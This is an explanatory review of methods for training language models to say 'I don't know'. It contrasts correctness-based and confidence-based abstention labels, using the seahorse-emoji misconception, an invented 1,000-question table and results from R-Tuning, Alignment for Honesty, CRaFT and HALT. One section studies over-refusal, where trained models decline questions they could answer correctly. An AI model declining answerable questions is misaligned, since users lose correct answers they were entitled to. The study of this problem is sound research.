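# Honesty versus accuracy as the target when language models are trained to say "I don't know"

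## When a model's confidence and the facts disagree

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They answer nearly every factual question, and some of their answers are false but read exactly like the true ones. Researchers call these errors hallucinations. One way to reduce them is to train the model to decline some questions (called abstention), usually by saying "I don't know".

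A developer who trains a model to abstain must choose which questions it should decline. The model can be trained to decline questions it gets wrong, which makes correctness the target, or questions where it is unsure of its answer, which makes confidence the target. The choice makes little difference for most questions, because models tend to be less sure when they are wrong. But the two targets conflict when a model is sure and wrong, or unsure and right.

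There is no seahorse emoji. A proposal to add one failed in 2018, and it is not among the nine additions planned for Unicode 18.0. Yet when asked whether one exists, ChatGPT answered "Yes", printed a tropical fish and then began to correct itself, as Futurism reported. According to duncan.dev's *LLMs and the seahorse emoji* (2025), GPT-5, Claude and other models make the same mistake, and so do many people. The post quotes Theia Vogel, who looked into the matter and guessed that either the models picked up a false memory common in their training text, or both models and people generalise from the sea creatures that do have an emoji.

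Judged by the facts, the model should have said "I don't know" rather than "yes", because no answer would have served the user better than a false one, though the best reply was "no". The case for "I don't know" is much weaker if we go by the model's own state, since it answered "yes" without hedging and ran into trouble only when it had to print the thing. A person with the same false memory who says "yes, I've seen it" is mistaken, but few would call her dishonest. If she had said "I don't know", she would have misreported what she believed.

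### Confidence, belief and the answer key

The question about the seahorse turns on what a model's "own state" amounts to, so the terms need some care.

*Intrinsic confidence* is how strongly the model itself favours an answer. Researchers can estimate it by asking the model the same question many times, with some randomness switched on, and counting how often the answers agree. They can also estimate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each piece of its answer, or from its internal activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it works. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026), a model with high intrinsic uncertainty about an answer is likely to give a conflicting one if asked again. The confidence a model states in writing ("I'm 90% sure") may not match its intrinsic confidence.

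Different measures of a model's confidence can give very different results. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Delusions of Large Language Models*, counted a wrong answer as strongly held if its confidence score was above the average for the model's right answers. Of the errors that Qwen2.5-7B, a mid-sized model, made on one set of trivia questions, 20.8% met that standard when confidence was measured by token probability, 32.1% when it was measured by agreement among samples, and more than three quarters when it was measured by the confidence the model stated in words. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested what predicts whether a model will abstain and found that stated confidence and token probability each carried information the other lacked. Whether a model counts as confident therefore always depends on the method and cutoff used, and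 a different choice would change how some answers are classified.

*Belief* is harder to define. Here it means the answer that a model gives consistently when nothing pushes it to say otherwise, with no claim about minds. This differs from confidence on a single occasion, and *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. The researchers picked questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly under a plain prompt. One of these, for a Llama model, was what gas concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off (hydrogen chloride). When they asked again after a preamble in the voice of a child who wants help with a school project, the model answered hydrogen gas, with a probability of 0.98. Its intrinsic confidence was high, but a harmless change of framing produced the answer, so it would be odd to say that the model believes it. The seahorse looks more like a real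 misconception, since the plain question is enough to bring it out.

People often describe abstention training as teaching a model to decline when it "believes its answer is wrong". In nearly every discussion of abstention, this means that the model is not confident its answer is right. Suppose that ten sampled answers to "What year did this bridge open?" give 1931 three times and seven other years once each. The model's best answer is 1931, with an agreement of 0.3. One can say that 1931 is probably wrong, but the model does not prefer any other year. To believe that 1931 is wrong in the stronger sense, it would have to favour another year, and then it would normally give that year, so this almost never happens. The exception is when a prompt or a reward pushes a model to give an answer it does not favour. That is close to lying in the ordinary sense, and it has to be corrected differently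 from guessing.

A *correctness label*, by contrast, records whether the model's answer matches a reference answer, and doesn't depend on anything inside the model. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) defines the label as 1 if the two answers are equal and 0 if they are not. The label can be wrong. As Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, a grader that looks for an exact text match will reject a valid answer that is missing from its list of accepted forms.

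In practice, a rule for when to abstain can depend on both the model's confidence and the facts. The confidence-based baselines in *Answering the Wrong Question* abstain when the model's confidence score falls below a cutoff. The cutoff is whichever of 99 values from 0.01 to 0.99 gives the lowest abstention error on a set of questions with known answers.

### Honest, truthful, undeluded

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, gave the distinction behind the seahorse case its clearest form. They define three properties of an AI system, where S stands for any statement, ∀S means "for every S", and the arrow means "implies":

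- *Honest*: the system states only what it believes. ∀S (states(S) ⇒ believes(S))
- *Truthful*: the system states only what is true. ∀S (states(S) ⇒ true(S))
- *Undeluded*: the system believes only what is true. ∀S (believes(S) ⇒ true(S))

A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful. Because it is honest, it states only what it believes, and because it is undeluded, everything it believes is true, so everything it states is true.

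A language model needs both honesty and true beliefs to give reliably accurate answers. An honest model will still give a false answer if it mistakenly believes that there is a seahorse emoji. A model whose beliefs are all true can give the same false answer by stating something it does not believe.

A system that states only truths is not necessarily honest, because it could guess without believing its answers and happen to be right every time. Evans and colleagues think that a fully truthful system is "almost guaranteed to be honest". That seems right for a system that makes thousands of statements, since it would not realistically guess correctly every time, but a single correct answer could be a lucky guess.

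The definition of honesty in *Truthful AI* (Evans et al., 2021) depends on what a system believes, but the paper takes no strong position on how to ascribe beliefs to AI. It expects that a good procedure would identify beliefs that predict what the system does where it acts competently and that correspond to the computations behind its behaviour. It leaves unclear whether GPT-3, the leading model of the time, had any such beliefs. The paper uses "truthful AI" to include systems that rarely state falsehoods, but reserves "honest AI" for completely honest systems, because complete honesty may be achievable. It still prefers truthfulness as the standard to enforce, partly because a system required only to be honest could come to believe falsehoods that it benefits from stating.

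A system that believes nothing and states nothing trivially meets all three definitions, a gap that matters a great deal for abstention. Evans and colleagues therefore want developers to also increase the chance that the system will state a truth when asked for it. They compare the two goals to soundness and completeness in logic, where a sound method proves nothing false and a complete one proves everything true. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" is perfectly sound but useless.

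The definitions also apply to "I don't know", which is itself a statement. Suppose training has taught a model to say it about the seahorse while the model still favours "yes". "I don't know" is then true, because "yes" is false and nobody can know something false, in the ordinary sense of "know". But nothing in the model's state supports the statement, so it is truthful but not honest, the reverse of the confident "yes" it replaced.

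### The four cases

A model can be confident or unsure, and right or wrong, which gives four kinds of answer. All four occur in real models. A confident wrong answer is a *misconception*, as in the seahorse example. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) includes an example of an unsure wrong answer. DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for someone's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Giving a different date each time is a clear sign of low confidence, yet the model answered despite the instruction.

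A correct answer that the model is unsure of is a *lucky guess*, though the name is slightly misleading. *HACK* (2025), which sorts hallucinations by how certain the model is and whether it has the relevant knowledge, found many correct answers with low certainty on questions where the model did know the answer. Some low-confidence answers are therefore correct because of what the model knows, even if the confidence score doesn't show it.

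The table uses invented numbers to show how much the choice of target matters. It assumes a test of 1,000 questions and a model that would get 580 right if it had to answer them all. It also assumes that a single cutoff divides the model's answers into confident and unsure, and that the model believes its confident answers. These are simplifications, because real confidence comes in degrees and the hydrochloric acid case shows that confidence and belief can differ. The third column applies the definitions of Evans and colleagues to an answer that the model gives without a qualifier such as "perhaps".

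| Case | Questions (invented) | A flat answer would be | Correctness target | Confidence target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 500 | honest and truthful | answer | answer |
| Confident and wrong (misconception) | 100 | honest, not truthful | decline | answer |
| Unsure and right (lucky guess) | 80 | truthful, not honest | answer | decline |
| Unsure and wrong | 320 | neither | decline | decline |

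Under the correctness target, the model should answer 580 questions (the 500 it gets right with confidence and the 80 lucky guesses) and decline 420. Under the confidence target, it should answer 600 (the same 500 and the 100 misconceptions) and decline 400. The two policies agree on 820 questions and disagree on 180, which are all the misconceptions and lucky guesses. Comparing only how often the model abstains would hide most of this disagreement, because the totals differ by just 20.

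A model that followed the correctness target perfectly would never give a wrong answer, while one that followed the confidence target perfectly would be wrong on 100 of its 600 answers, or about 17%. The correctness target is therefore better if accuracy is all that one wants and the model can follow it. The developer has an answer key during training, but the model has none when a user asks it something new, so it can decline to state its misconceptions only if something internal distinguishes them from the things it gets right. Yona and colleagues doubt that such a difference reliably exists. They call a model's confident errors "honest mistakes" and hold that only more knowledge will remove them.

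The third column also assumes a flat answer, meaning one without a hedge. "It might be 1931" claims less than "1931", and a model can be confident in the weaker claim while unsure of the stronger one. Neither target in its simple form allows for hedged answers, because the model can only answer or decline.

### Calibration and discrimination

Judging how well a model's confidence indicates correctness takes two measures, and a good score on one is little evidence of a good score on the other.

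*Calibration* is the match between a confidence level and the share of answers that are right at that level. If a model attaches 70% confidence to each of ten answers and seven are right, it is well calibrated on those ten. Calibration describes the group, so it doesn't show which three answers are wrong. Yona and colleagues describe the extreme case of a model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores are useless for choosing which questions to decline.

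*Discrimination* is how well the confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model gives two right answers, with scores of 0.99 and 0.97, and two wrong ones, with scores of 0.95 and 0.93. The model is badly calibrated, since its confidence averages 96% and only half its answers are right. But its discrimination is perfect, because a cutoff at 0.96 separates all the right answers from the wrong ones.

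The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Terven and colleagues explain it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the score is no better than chance. Yona and colleagues reviewed published results and found that values for realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. Confidence that a model states in words can separate right answers from wrong ones less well. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), wrong answers usually came with somewhat lower self-reported confidence than right ones, but for one DeepSeek configuration the two averages were nearly identical.

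At AUROC values in that range, reducing errors by abstaining also means losing many correct answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting errors to 5% by abstaining on low scores meant discarding 52% of the model's correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the loss was still about 28%.

The invented test behaves in much the same way. Suppose the model gives 83% confidence to each of its 600 confident answers and 20% to each of its 400 unsure ones. Its calibration is then as good as it can be, since 500 of the 600 and 80 of the 400 are right. Discrimination is measured by pairing each right answer with each wrong one, which gives 580 × 420 = 243,600 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 160,000 pairs and the lower score in 8,000, and the other 75,600 are ties. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is 0.81, near the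 top of the range that real models reach.

The 100 misconceptions still have exactly the same confidence score as 500 right answers, so a cutoff above 83% would remove them only by declining all 600. To decline the 100 and keep the 500, the model needs some other signal that tells them apart. Training on correctness labels rests partly on the uncertain assumption that the model contains such a signal.

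## Training on whether the answer was correct

The simplest way to train a model to abstain needs a set of questions with an answer key. The developer then takes five steps:

1. Have the model answer each question, once or several times.
2. Compare its answers with the reference answers.
3. Sort the questions into those the model "knows" and those it doesn't, according to how it did.
4. Write a target response for each question. For the unknown ones, this includes "I don't know" or something similar.
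5. Fine-tune the model on the target responses, which means adjusting its parameters so that it becomes more likely to produce them.

Researchers developed this method in 2023 and 2024, on models that are now several generations old. Later work still uses the answer key, but some developers mark the parts of an answer instead of the whole, and others reward the model for correct answers instead of training it on written targets.

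None of the five steps requires measuring the model's confidence. But the trained model has no answer key. At best it has learned to say "I don't know" when its internal state resembles those that accompanied wrong answers in training, so the result depends on how closely the model's errors correlate with its doubt.

### One answer per question

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) sorts questions by whether the model's single answer to each one matches the reference. Questions with matching answers go into the "certain" set, and the rest go into the "uncertain" set. These names are misleading because one answer doesn't show how certain the model is, so a question can land in the certain set because the model guessed luckily, or in the uncertain set because the model holds a misconception.

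For both sets, the training text contains the question, the reference answer rather than a refusal, and a follow-up: "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?" It ends with "I am sure" for the certain set and "I am unsure" for the uncertain set. One question in the paper is where Blaine Willenborg was born. The reference answer is Miami, but a model with ordinary fine-tuning answered New York. If a model made that mistake on a training question, the text would give Miami as the answer, followed by "I am unsure". The model would learn to answer Miami and to doubt that answer, and its own answer, New York, would not appear in the text.

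Zhang and colleagues chose this format because it uses all the reference answers and gives an answer and a degree of certainty for every question. They score the result by average precision, which is high when the model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning by less than half a point for all three models when the test covered the same domains as the training. On new domains, it scored 77.3 with LLaMA-13B, against 64.1 for ordinary fine-tuning, but with the smaller LLaMA-7B it scored 74.6 against 78.1.

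One variant, closer to what most people mean by abstention, replaces the reference answers to the uncertain questions with an expression of ignorance. LLaMA-13B trained this way answered 44% of the ParaRel questions from familiar domains and got 87.1% of those right. With ordinary fine-tuning, it answered all of them and got 66.5% right. Per 1,000 questions, the variant produced 383 right and 57 wrong answers, compared with 665 right and 335 wrong under ordinary fine-tuning. It therefore lost about one correct answer for each error it avoided (282 and 278, respectively).

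A model trained this way also declines questions that have no answer. When asked about invented creatures and other made-up concepts, LLaMA-13B refused 98% of the time after training with the standard version of R-Tuning, compared with 2% after ordinary fine-tuning. Any answer to such a question would be wrong, so the test provides little evidence about misconceptions on questions that have answers.

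### Ten answers and a threshold

A label based on a single answer is noisy. In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) instead sample ten answers to each question and compute the share that are correct, which they call *expected accuracy*. Drawing on the *Analects* of Confucius, they consider a model honest if it answers what it knows and admits what it doesn't, and they formalize this with two functions.

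The first, *c*, is 1 if the response is correct, 0 if it is wrong and −1 if it amounts to "I don't know". The second, *k*, is 1 if the model counts as knowing the answer and −1 if it does not. A response counts as honest when *k* × *c* = 1.

A response can meet this condition only by correctly answering a known question (1 × 1) or refusing an unknown one (−1 × −1). A wrong answer makes the product 0, so it never counts as honest, even if the model firmly believes it. By the definition in *Truthful AI*, such a sincere misconception is honest. A correct answer to an unknown question also fails, because the product is −1.

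Yang and colleagues tested three ways of sorting the questions and writing the targets:

- *Absolute* counts a question as known if its expected accuracy is at least 0.1, so one right answer in ten is enough. The target is one of the model's own correct answers, picked at random. For unknown questions it is a fixed apology for being unable to answer.
- *Confidence* sorts the questions in the same way but puts a statement of confidence before each known answer, either a percentage or a phrase such as "I'm fairly confident that".
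- *Multisample* turns each of the ten answers into a separate training example. Correct answers stay as they are, and the apology replaces the wrong ones.

Because its threshold is low, Absolute teaches the model to state some of its lucky guesses as facts. In the bridge example, the model dated the opening to 1931 in three samples out of ten and to seven other years once each. If the bridge opened in one of those seven years, the expected accuracy is 0.1, which is enough for the question to count as known. The target response then gives that year without a hedge, even though the model gave 1931 more often.

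The percentages in Confidence come from the share of correct answers, not from how much the answers agree. Ten identical wrong answers agree perfectly but have an expected accuracy of 0, so the model is trained to apologize for having no confidence at all.

Multisample keeps more of the information in the ten samples. If nine are right, nine training examples contain an answer and one contains the apology. A model that reproduced these proportions would decline a question about as often as it used to get it wrong. The tests used no random sampling, so such a model would probably decline mainly the questions that most of its earlier samples got wrong, which is a much stricter cutoff than one right answer in ten.

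To score the results, Yang and colleagues compare each model's responses before and after training:

- *Prudence* = declined ÷ (declined + wrong), counted after training, over the questions that the original model did not get right.
- *Over-conservativeness* = declined ÷ all, counted after training, over the questions that the original model got right.
- *Honesty score* = ½ × (prudence + 1 − over-conservativeness).

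A model that answers every question scores 50%, and so does one that declines every question. The formulas also give a higher score for following the correctness target than for following the confidence target. In the invented test of 1,000 questions, a model that followed the correctness target perfectly would decline all 420 questions it would get wrong and none of the 580 it would get right, for an honesty score of 100%. A model that followed the confidence target perfectly would decline 320 of the 420 and 80 of the 580. Its prudence would be 76.2% and its over-conservativeness 13.8%, so its honesty score would be 81.2%, almost 19 points lower because it matched its answers to its own confidence.

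The experiments used 8,000 training questions from TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset. These were split evenly between questions the model at first got right and those it did not. The table gives LLaMA2-Chat-13B's results, in per cent, on separate TriviaQA questions. Accuracy is the share of all questions the model answered correctly, including the few where it apologised first.

| Method | Honesty score | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Accuracy |
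|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 50.00 | 0 | 0 | 73.71 |
| Prompt that permits "I don't know" | 60.64 | 33.77 | 12.50 | 64.70 |
| Absolute | 68.88 | 47.70 | 9.94 | 71.30 |
| Confidence (percentages) | 74.37 | 61.11 | 12.38 | 69.80 |
| Confidence (phrases) | 74.12 | 58.91 | 10.68 | 73.34 |
| Multisample | 75.91 | 67.72 | 15.89 | 68.88 |

Multisample has the best honesty score, though it declines about one in six questions that the original model got right. The Confidence rows use the same sorting as Absolute, but adding a statement of confidence to the known answers surprisingly raised prudence by 11 to 13 points. The model apparently learns more from a graded signal than from a split into known and unknown.

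The training transferred well to some new questions. When asked who wrote scientific papers from 2023, information it could not have learned, the model declined 86.2% of the time after Multisample and 34.2% after Absolute. The training transferred badly to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, where Multisample's prudence was 9.5%. Adding 284 MMLU questions to the training set raised this to 79.0%, but the model then declined 44.6% of the questions it had previously got right, and its accuracy fell from 49.9% to 33.7%. If it had learned a general way to tell which questions it could answer, a few hundred examples in a new format should not have changed its behaviour so much.

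The format of the targets also matters. For comparison, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on the reference answers to the unknown questions instead of apologies. Its accuracy fell to 87.7% on easy questions that the original model had answered perfectly. They suspect that forcing a model to give answers it doesn't know teaches it to make things up. R-Tuning's standard format also trains on such answers, though it adds an expression of doubt.

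### What the labels assume about wrong answers

Yang and colleagues want models to be honest in the sense of saying what they believe. They can't observe a model's beliefs, so they use the correctness of its answers, which they acknowledge is only a stand-in for what it knows. They assume that current models rarely lie unless prompted or trained to, and that when a common model gets a general knowledge question wrong, it has more likely made something up than learned a false belief. They apply the second assumption to datasets such as TriviaQA but not to TruthfulQA, a benchmark about falsehoods that people commonly repeat.

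The assumption fits one of their examples well. They asked which conductor was married to one of the subjects of the film *Hilary and Jackie*. The answer is Daniel Barenboim. In four attempts, the untrained model named John Gielgud, Simon Rattle, Neville Marriner and Colin Davis, so it plainly had no settled answer. After training, it declined to answer. A developer who measured agreement among the answers would also have wanted it to decline.

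Some evidence suggests that such cases are common. Zhang and colleagues had a second model, GPT-3.5-turbo, answer the questions in their two sets and measured how much its answers varied. For the ParaRel questions sorted by LLaMA-13B's answers, the average entropy, a measure of spread, was 0.744 in the uncertain set and 0.436 in the certain set. This suggests that the questions one model gets wrong tend to be ones that another model answers less consistently. However, when a fact-checking dataset was sorted by one small model's answers, GPT-3.5-turbo's answers varied more in the certain set.

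Training on correctness treats every error as made up because most are assumed to be. Even if errors are "more likely made up", a large minority could still be misconceptions. In Xu and colleagues' counts for one Qwen model, even the lowest classed a fifth of its errors as strongly held. Each such error in a training set becomes an example in which the model disclaims an answer it favours.

Yang and colleagues call these errors *faithful hallucinations*, meaning false statements that match what the model has learned. Fixing one seems impossible to them without giving the model outside information or editing what it knows, because the model is honestly reporting its belief. But the function *k* can't distinguish faithful hallucinations from inventions. A model that says there is a seahorse emoji in all ten samples has an expected accuracy of 0, so the recipe would train it to apologise for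 being unable to answer.

Another example from Yang and colleagues comes close to this. One TriviaQA question is whether Thomas Edison was afraid of the dark, and the reference answer is "True", which they call controversial. Before training, the model either denied this or said there was no evidence for it in all four responses shown. After training, it apologised for being unable to answer, then said there is no record of Edison being afraid of the dark. They see this as a sign of flexibility, but the apology was inaccurate, because the model did have an answer and went on to give it.

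The labels can also err in the opposite direction, by counting lucky guesses as knowledge. If a model picks at random among four options on a multiple-choice question, the chance that at least one of ten samples is right is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. Under a threshold of 0.1, nearly every such question would count as known. Raising the threshold helps with guesses, and Yang and colleagues found that it made the model more prudent and more conservative. But no threshold can correct the label for a misconception, because the model's expected accuracy on that question is at or near zero.

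Developers who already have ten samples can at least check how far the assumption holds for their own data. If the wrong answers to a question differ from one another, the model probably made them up. If they agree, the shared answer may be a misconception, and the developer could correct it or leave the question out.

### Why models decline questions they could answer

Training on correctness labels also makes the model give fewer right answers. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, cite an earlier experiment in which accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 45.1% to 28.6% after this kind of training. They call the problem *over-refusal*, trace it to two conflicts in the training data, and propose a method called CRaFT to address it.

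A *static conflict* arises when a model represents two questions similarly, but the target is "I don't know" for one and an ordinary answer for the other. Zhu and colleagues used activations from the model's last layer to match each question that had an "I don't know" target with the most similar question that had an ordinary answer. Across several models and datasets, they found substantial numbers of pairs with a similarity above 0.97, where 1 is the maximum.

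The invented test shows how such conflicts can lead a model to decline questions it could answer correctly. Zhu and colleagues used four "I don't know" examples for every answered one. Suppose a developer draws 1,000 training examples in that ratio from a large pool with the same proportions as the test. About 172 of the 200 answered examples will be confident and right, and about 190 of the 800 "I don't know" examples will be misconceptions. If the model has only its confidence to go by, it can't tell these 362 cases apart, and the target is "I don't know" in slightly more than half of them. Declining them all therefore fits the data best, even though the model would get some of them right. In the original proportions of 500 to 100, answering them all would fit best. Real confidence comes in degrees, so the effect should be less drastic in practice, but the mix of examples clearly matters.

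A *dynamic conflict* arises because fine-tuning changes what the model can answer, while the training targets still reflect what it could answer at the start. If a question becomes answerable halfway through, the model keeps learning to decline it. To estimate how often this happens, Zhu and colleagues briefly trained LLaMA3-8B-Instruct on questions it already answered correctly, then retested it. On MMLU, the probability of the right option rose for 69% of the questions where it had been below one half, though some of these rises were too small to make the answer correct. On TriviaQA, comparable improvements occurred for only 12% to 23% of the questions the model had answered poorly, depending on the amount of training, so the problem may be much smaller for open-ended questions.

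CRaFT deals with both conflicts by leaving examples out. It drops the weak questions on which the model improved in the trial run. It keeps the questions the model gets right with the most certain answers and those it gets wrong with the least certain answers. Certainty means agreement among the sampled answers or, for multiple-choice questions, how far the probabilities favour one option.

This selection tends to remove misconceptions and lucky guesses, leaving mostly questions on which the correctness target and the confidence target agree. CRaFT therefore departs from the pure correctness recipe, although it still needs an answer key. It gives the model no direct instruction about questions where the two targets disagree, so the model's behaviour on them depends on how it generalises.

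Zhu and colleagues justify using certainty with a mathematical argument that similar questions must have similar certainty, while correctness can change abruptly between them. That is true if correctness means whether the model's top answer is right, but in multiple-choice tests they measure it by the probability of the right option, which changes as smoothly as certainty does. The measured overlap between the two groups is better evidence than the argument.

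The results are also less of a cure for over-refusal than the name suggests. CRaFT gave fewer correct answers than plain correctness training in seven of eight comparisons. For LLaMA3-8B-Instruct on MMLU, correct answers fell from 63.9% to 53.3% of all questions, and wrong ones from 21.6% to 9.6%. CRaFT still came out ahead on the score that Zhu and colleagues designed, which simplifies to

score = correct − wrong × (original correct ÷ original wrong),

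where all four quantities are shares of the test questions. The original model got about twice as many MMLU questions right as wrong, so each wrong answer cancels about two right ones. By that standard it was worth losing 10.6 points of correct answers to avoid 12 points of wrong ones, but a user who minded the two equally would gain very little. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries that played no part in the training, simply telling the same LLaMA3 model that it could say "I don't know" scored higher than either kind of training.

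### Labels on parts of an answer

The methods described so far accept or reject an answer as a whole, which suits trivia better than a biography or a proof. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues, 2026) labels each part of an answer for correctness. The model writes a full response, which a program splits into single facts, sentences, reasoning steps or lines of code. A larger model, Llama3-405B, then compares these fragments with a reference and marks the errors.

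HALT then edits each response according to how its fragments relate to each other. The facts in a biography are largely independent, so HALT deletes only the false ones. But when each step builds on the last, as in a calculation, it cuts the response at the first error and ends it with "Unsure from here". The edited responses become the training targets. Developers can also adjust how cautious the model is by sampling several responses to each question and choosing which one to build the target from. Choosing a worse response makes the model more cautious.

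Franzmeyer and colleagues set HALT for high correctness and used it to train a single Llama3-70B model on biographies, mathematics, medicine and coding. The model's fragments were correct 87% of the time, compared with 51% after ordinary fine-tuning. However, its responses were only 53% as complete as those produced after ordinary fine-tuning, and on average they contained only 25% of the fragments needed for a full answer. Shorter responses alone do not explain the gain in correctness. On a measure that combines correctness and completeness, HALT generally did better than a baseline that cut responses to the same length without regard to errors, and better than one that either gave its whole response or declined to answer.

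The labels are imperfect. When checked against 300 hand-marked responses for each subject, Llama3-405B mislabeled an average of 0.27 out of 9.58 facts per biography, but 1.14 out of 7.85 lines per program. As a result, some correct code is placed after "Unsure from here", and some faulty code stays in the targets.

*High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* describes the aim as a model that writes only what it is confident about. But the marking step compares fragments with a reference and never measures confidence, so it treats a false date that the model would repeat every time the same as one it invented on the spot. This creates an honesty problem when the edit inserts "Unsure from here" at a step the model was sure of, because the text then falsely claims that the model was unsure. Leaving a false statement the model is confident in out of a biography makes the text more accurate without claiming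 anything about the model's confidence.

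## Training on how confident the model is

A developer who has questions but no answer key can still train a model to abstain. The developer measures the model's confidence in each answer, picks a cut-off, and sets the target response to "I don't know" where confidence falls below it and to the model's own answer everywhere else. Fine-tuning then works as it does with correctness labels.

Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, applied this recipe to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They took one answer to each question with the sampling randomness turned almost off, to serve as the target if the model was confident enough. They then took ten more with the randomness turned up. A second model sorted these ten into groups with the same meaning, so that "Paris is France's capital" and "The capital of France is Paris"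 counted as one answer. The spread across the groups is the *semantic entropy*:

entropy = −Σ p × ln p,

where p is the share of the ten answers that fall in a group, and the sum runs over all the groups. The entropy is 0 if all ten answers agree and about 2.30 if they all differ. In the bridge example, where 1931 comes up three times and seven other years once each, it is 1.97. Under any cut-off below that, the target is "I don't know", even if the bridge did open in 1931. A model that affirms the seahorse emoji ten times has an entropy of 0, and the recipe trains it to go on saying yes.

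Each label fits its model's state. "I don't know" fairly describes a model that gives eight different years, and "yes" is the answer the other model would give anyway. But how well the labels fit depends on how well the confidence measurement captures what the model believes.

### What each reading takes belief to be

Researchers mostly use four kinds of reading, and each implies a different idea of what it is for a model to believe its answer.

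- *Agreement among samples* treats a belief as an answer that the model keeps giving. This is close to the everyday idea that people believe what they would say again if asked. However, sampling under a single prompt doesn't show whether the answer would survive a harmless change of framing, as the one about hydrochloric acid did not.
- *Token probability* treats a belief as a preference for certain words at one moment. A model that is sure of a fact can still have a low score for any one way of phrasing it.
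- *The model's own rating* treats a belief as something the model can report. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) sets out two accounts of such ratings. They may just put the token probabilities into words, or they may come from a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.
- *A classifier on activations* treats a belief as a pattern inside the network that tends to accompany right answers. As Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, researchers train these classifiers on correctness labels. A developer who uses one has therefore brought the answer key back in.

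The readings often disagree. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) compared several of them on 1,000 trivia questions for Gemma 3 4B, a small model. The model's own ratings separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.554, because 97.7% of them were near the maximum. The entropy of the token probabilities reached 0.701, and classifiers on activations reached between 0.619 and 0.837, depending on where in the network the activations came from. Such a model would probably rate itself almost certain of 1931 in the bridge example, when only three of its ten samples gave that year. A cut-off on agreement among the samples would then make it decline a question that it would answer under a cut-off on its rating.

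The token probability a model assigns to an answer can vary with the text that comes before it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each model's answer fixed and changed only the preceding text. The average score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The change also affected how answers ranked against each other, and in 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset it reversed whether token probability or the model's own rating was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Kim and Kang also supplied answers for the models to rate. The ratings barely separated right answers from plausible wrong ones, and they were biased towards wrong answers that the model had itself given. This bias makes the ratings worse at predicting correctness, but one would expect it in an honest report of belief.

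Agreement in meaning did best on average among the training-free readings that Ni and colleagues compared, with an AUROC of 0.736 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on five datasets. But on one of these, 2WikiMultihopQA, where questions require the model to combine several facts, agreement scored 0.554 and the model's own rating scored 0.732 when the prompt included examples. Agreement is also of little use among answers with a very high token probability. For answers at 0.95 or above, *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that agreement had AUROCs of 0.535 and 0.516 for two models, compared with 0.686 and 0.732 for the entropy of the model's final-layer probabilities. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared three readings on hard questions and concluded that none was reliable enough to decide on its own when a model should abstain, although it used only 50 questions per benchmark.

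The name of a confidence measure can be misleading. Cacioli reports an AUROC of 0.999 for "self-consistency", but his version counts how many of ten samples are *correct*, so it measures expected accuracy rather than consistency.

### Labels that ignore the truth

R-Tuning marks a training question "sure" or "unsure" according to whether the model answered it correctly. A variant, R-Tuning-U, uses the model's confidence instead. Zhang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and computed their entropy with the formula above, but counted each distinct answer separately rather than grouping answers by meaning. They marked the half of the questions with the highest entropy "I am unsure" and the other half "I am sure".

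The table gives the average precision of both versions, in per cent, with R-Tuning first and R-Tuning-U second.

| Test questions | OpenLLaMA-3B | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, familiar domains | 93.2 / 93.3 | 93.6 / 94.4 | 94.4 / 95.4 |
| ParaRel, new domains | 69.4 / 72.0 | 74.6 / 76.4 | 77.3 / 80.9 |
| MMLU, familiar domains | 25.0 / 24.6 | 59.1 / 64.7 | 68.9 / 66.0 |
| MMLU, new domains | 24.8 / 25.5 | 68.7 / 67.7 | 77.4 / 72.7 |

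R-Tuning-U did better in eight of the twelve comparisons, including all six on ParaRel, and its four losses were all on MMLU. The smallest model's MMLU scores are close to chance for four-option questions, so its two comparisons there are weak evidence.

As in the original R-Tuning, the training text for every question still contained the reference answer, and only the mark after it depended on the model's confidence. The experiment therefore shows that confidence can replace correctness in deciding where to express doubt, but not that a developer can train without reference answers.

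It is still odd that these marks did so well, since average precision depends on which answers are correct and the marks were made without checking the answers. The invented test of 1,000 questions illustrates a possible reason. If the model has only its confidence to go by, the policy that fits the correctness labels best is to answer all 600 confident questions and decline all 400 unsure ones. Confidence labels teach this policy directly, without the noise that correctness labels add on the 100 misconceptions and 80 lucky guesses.

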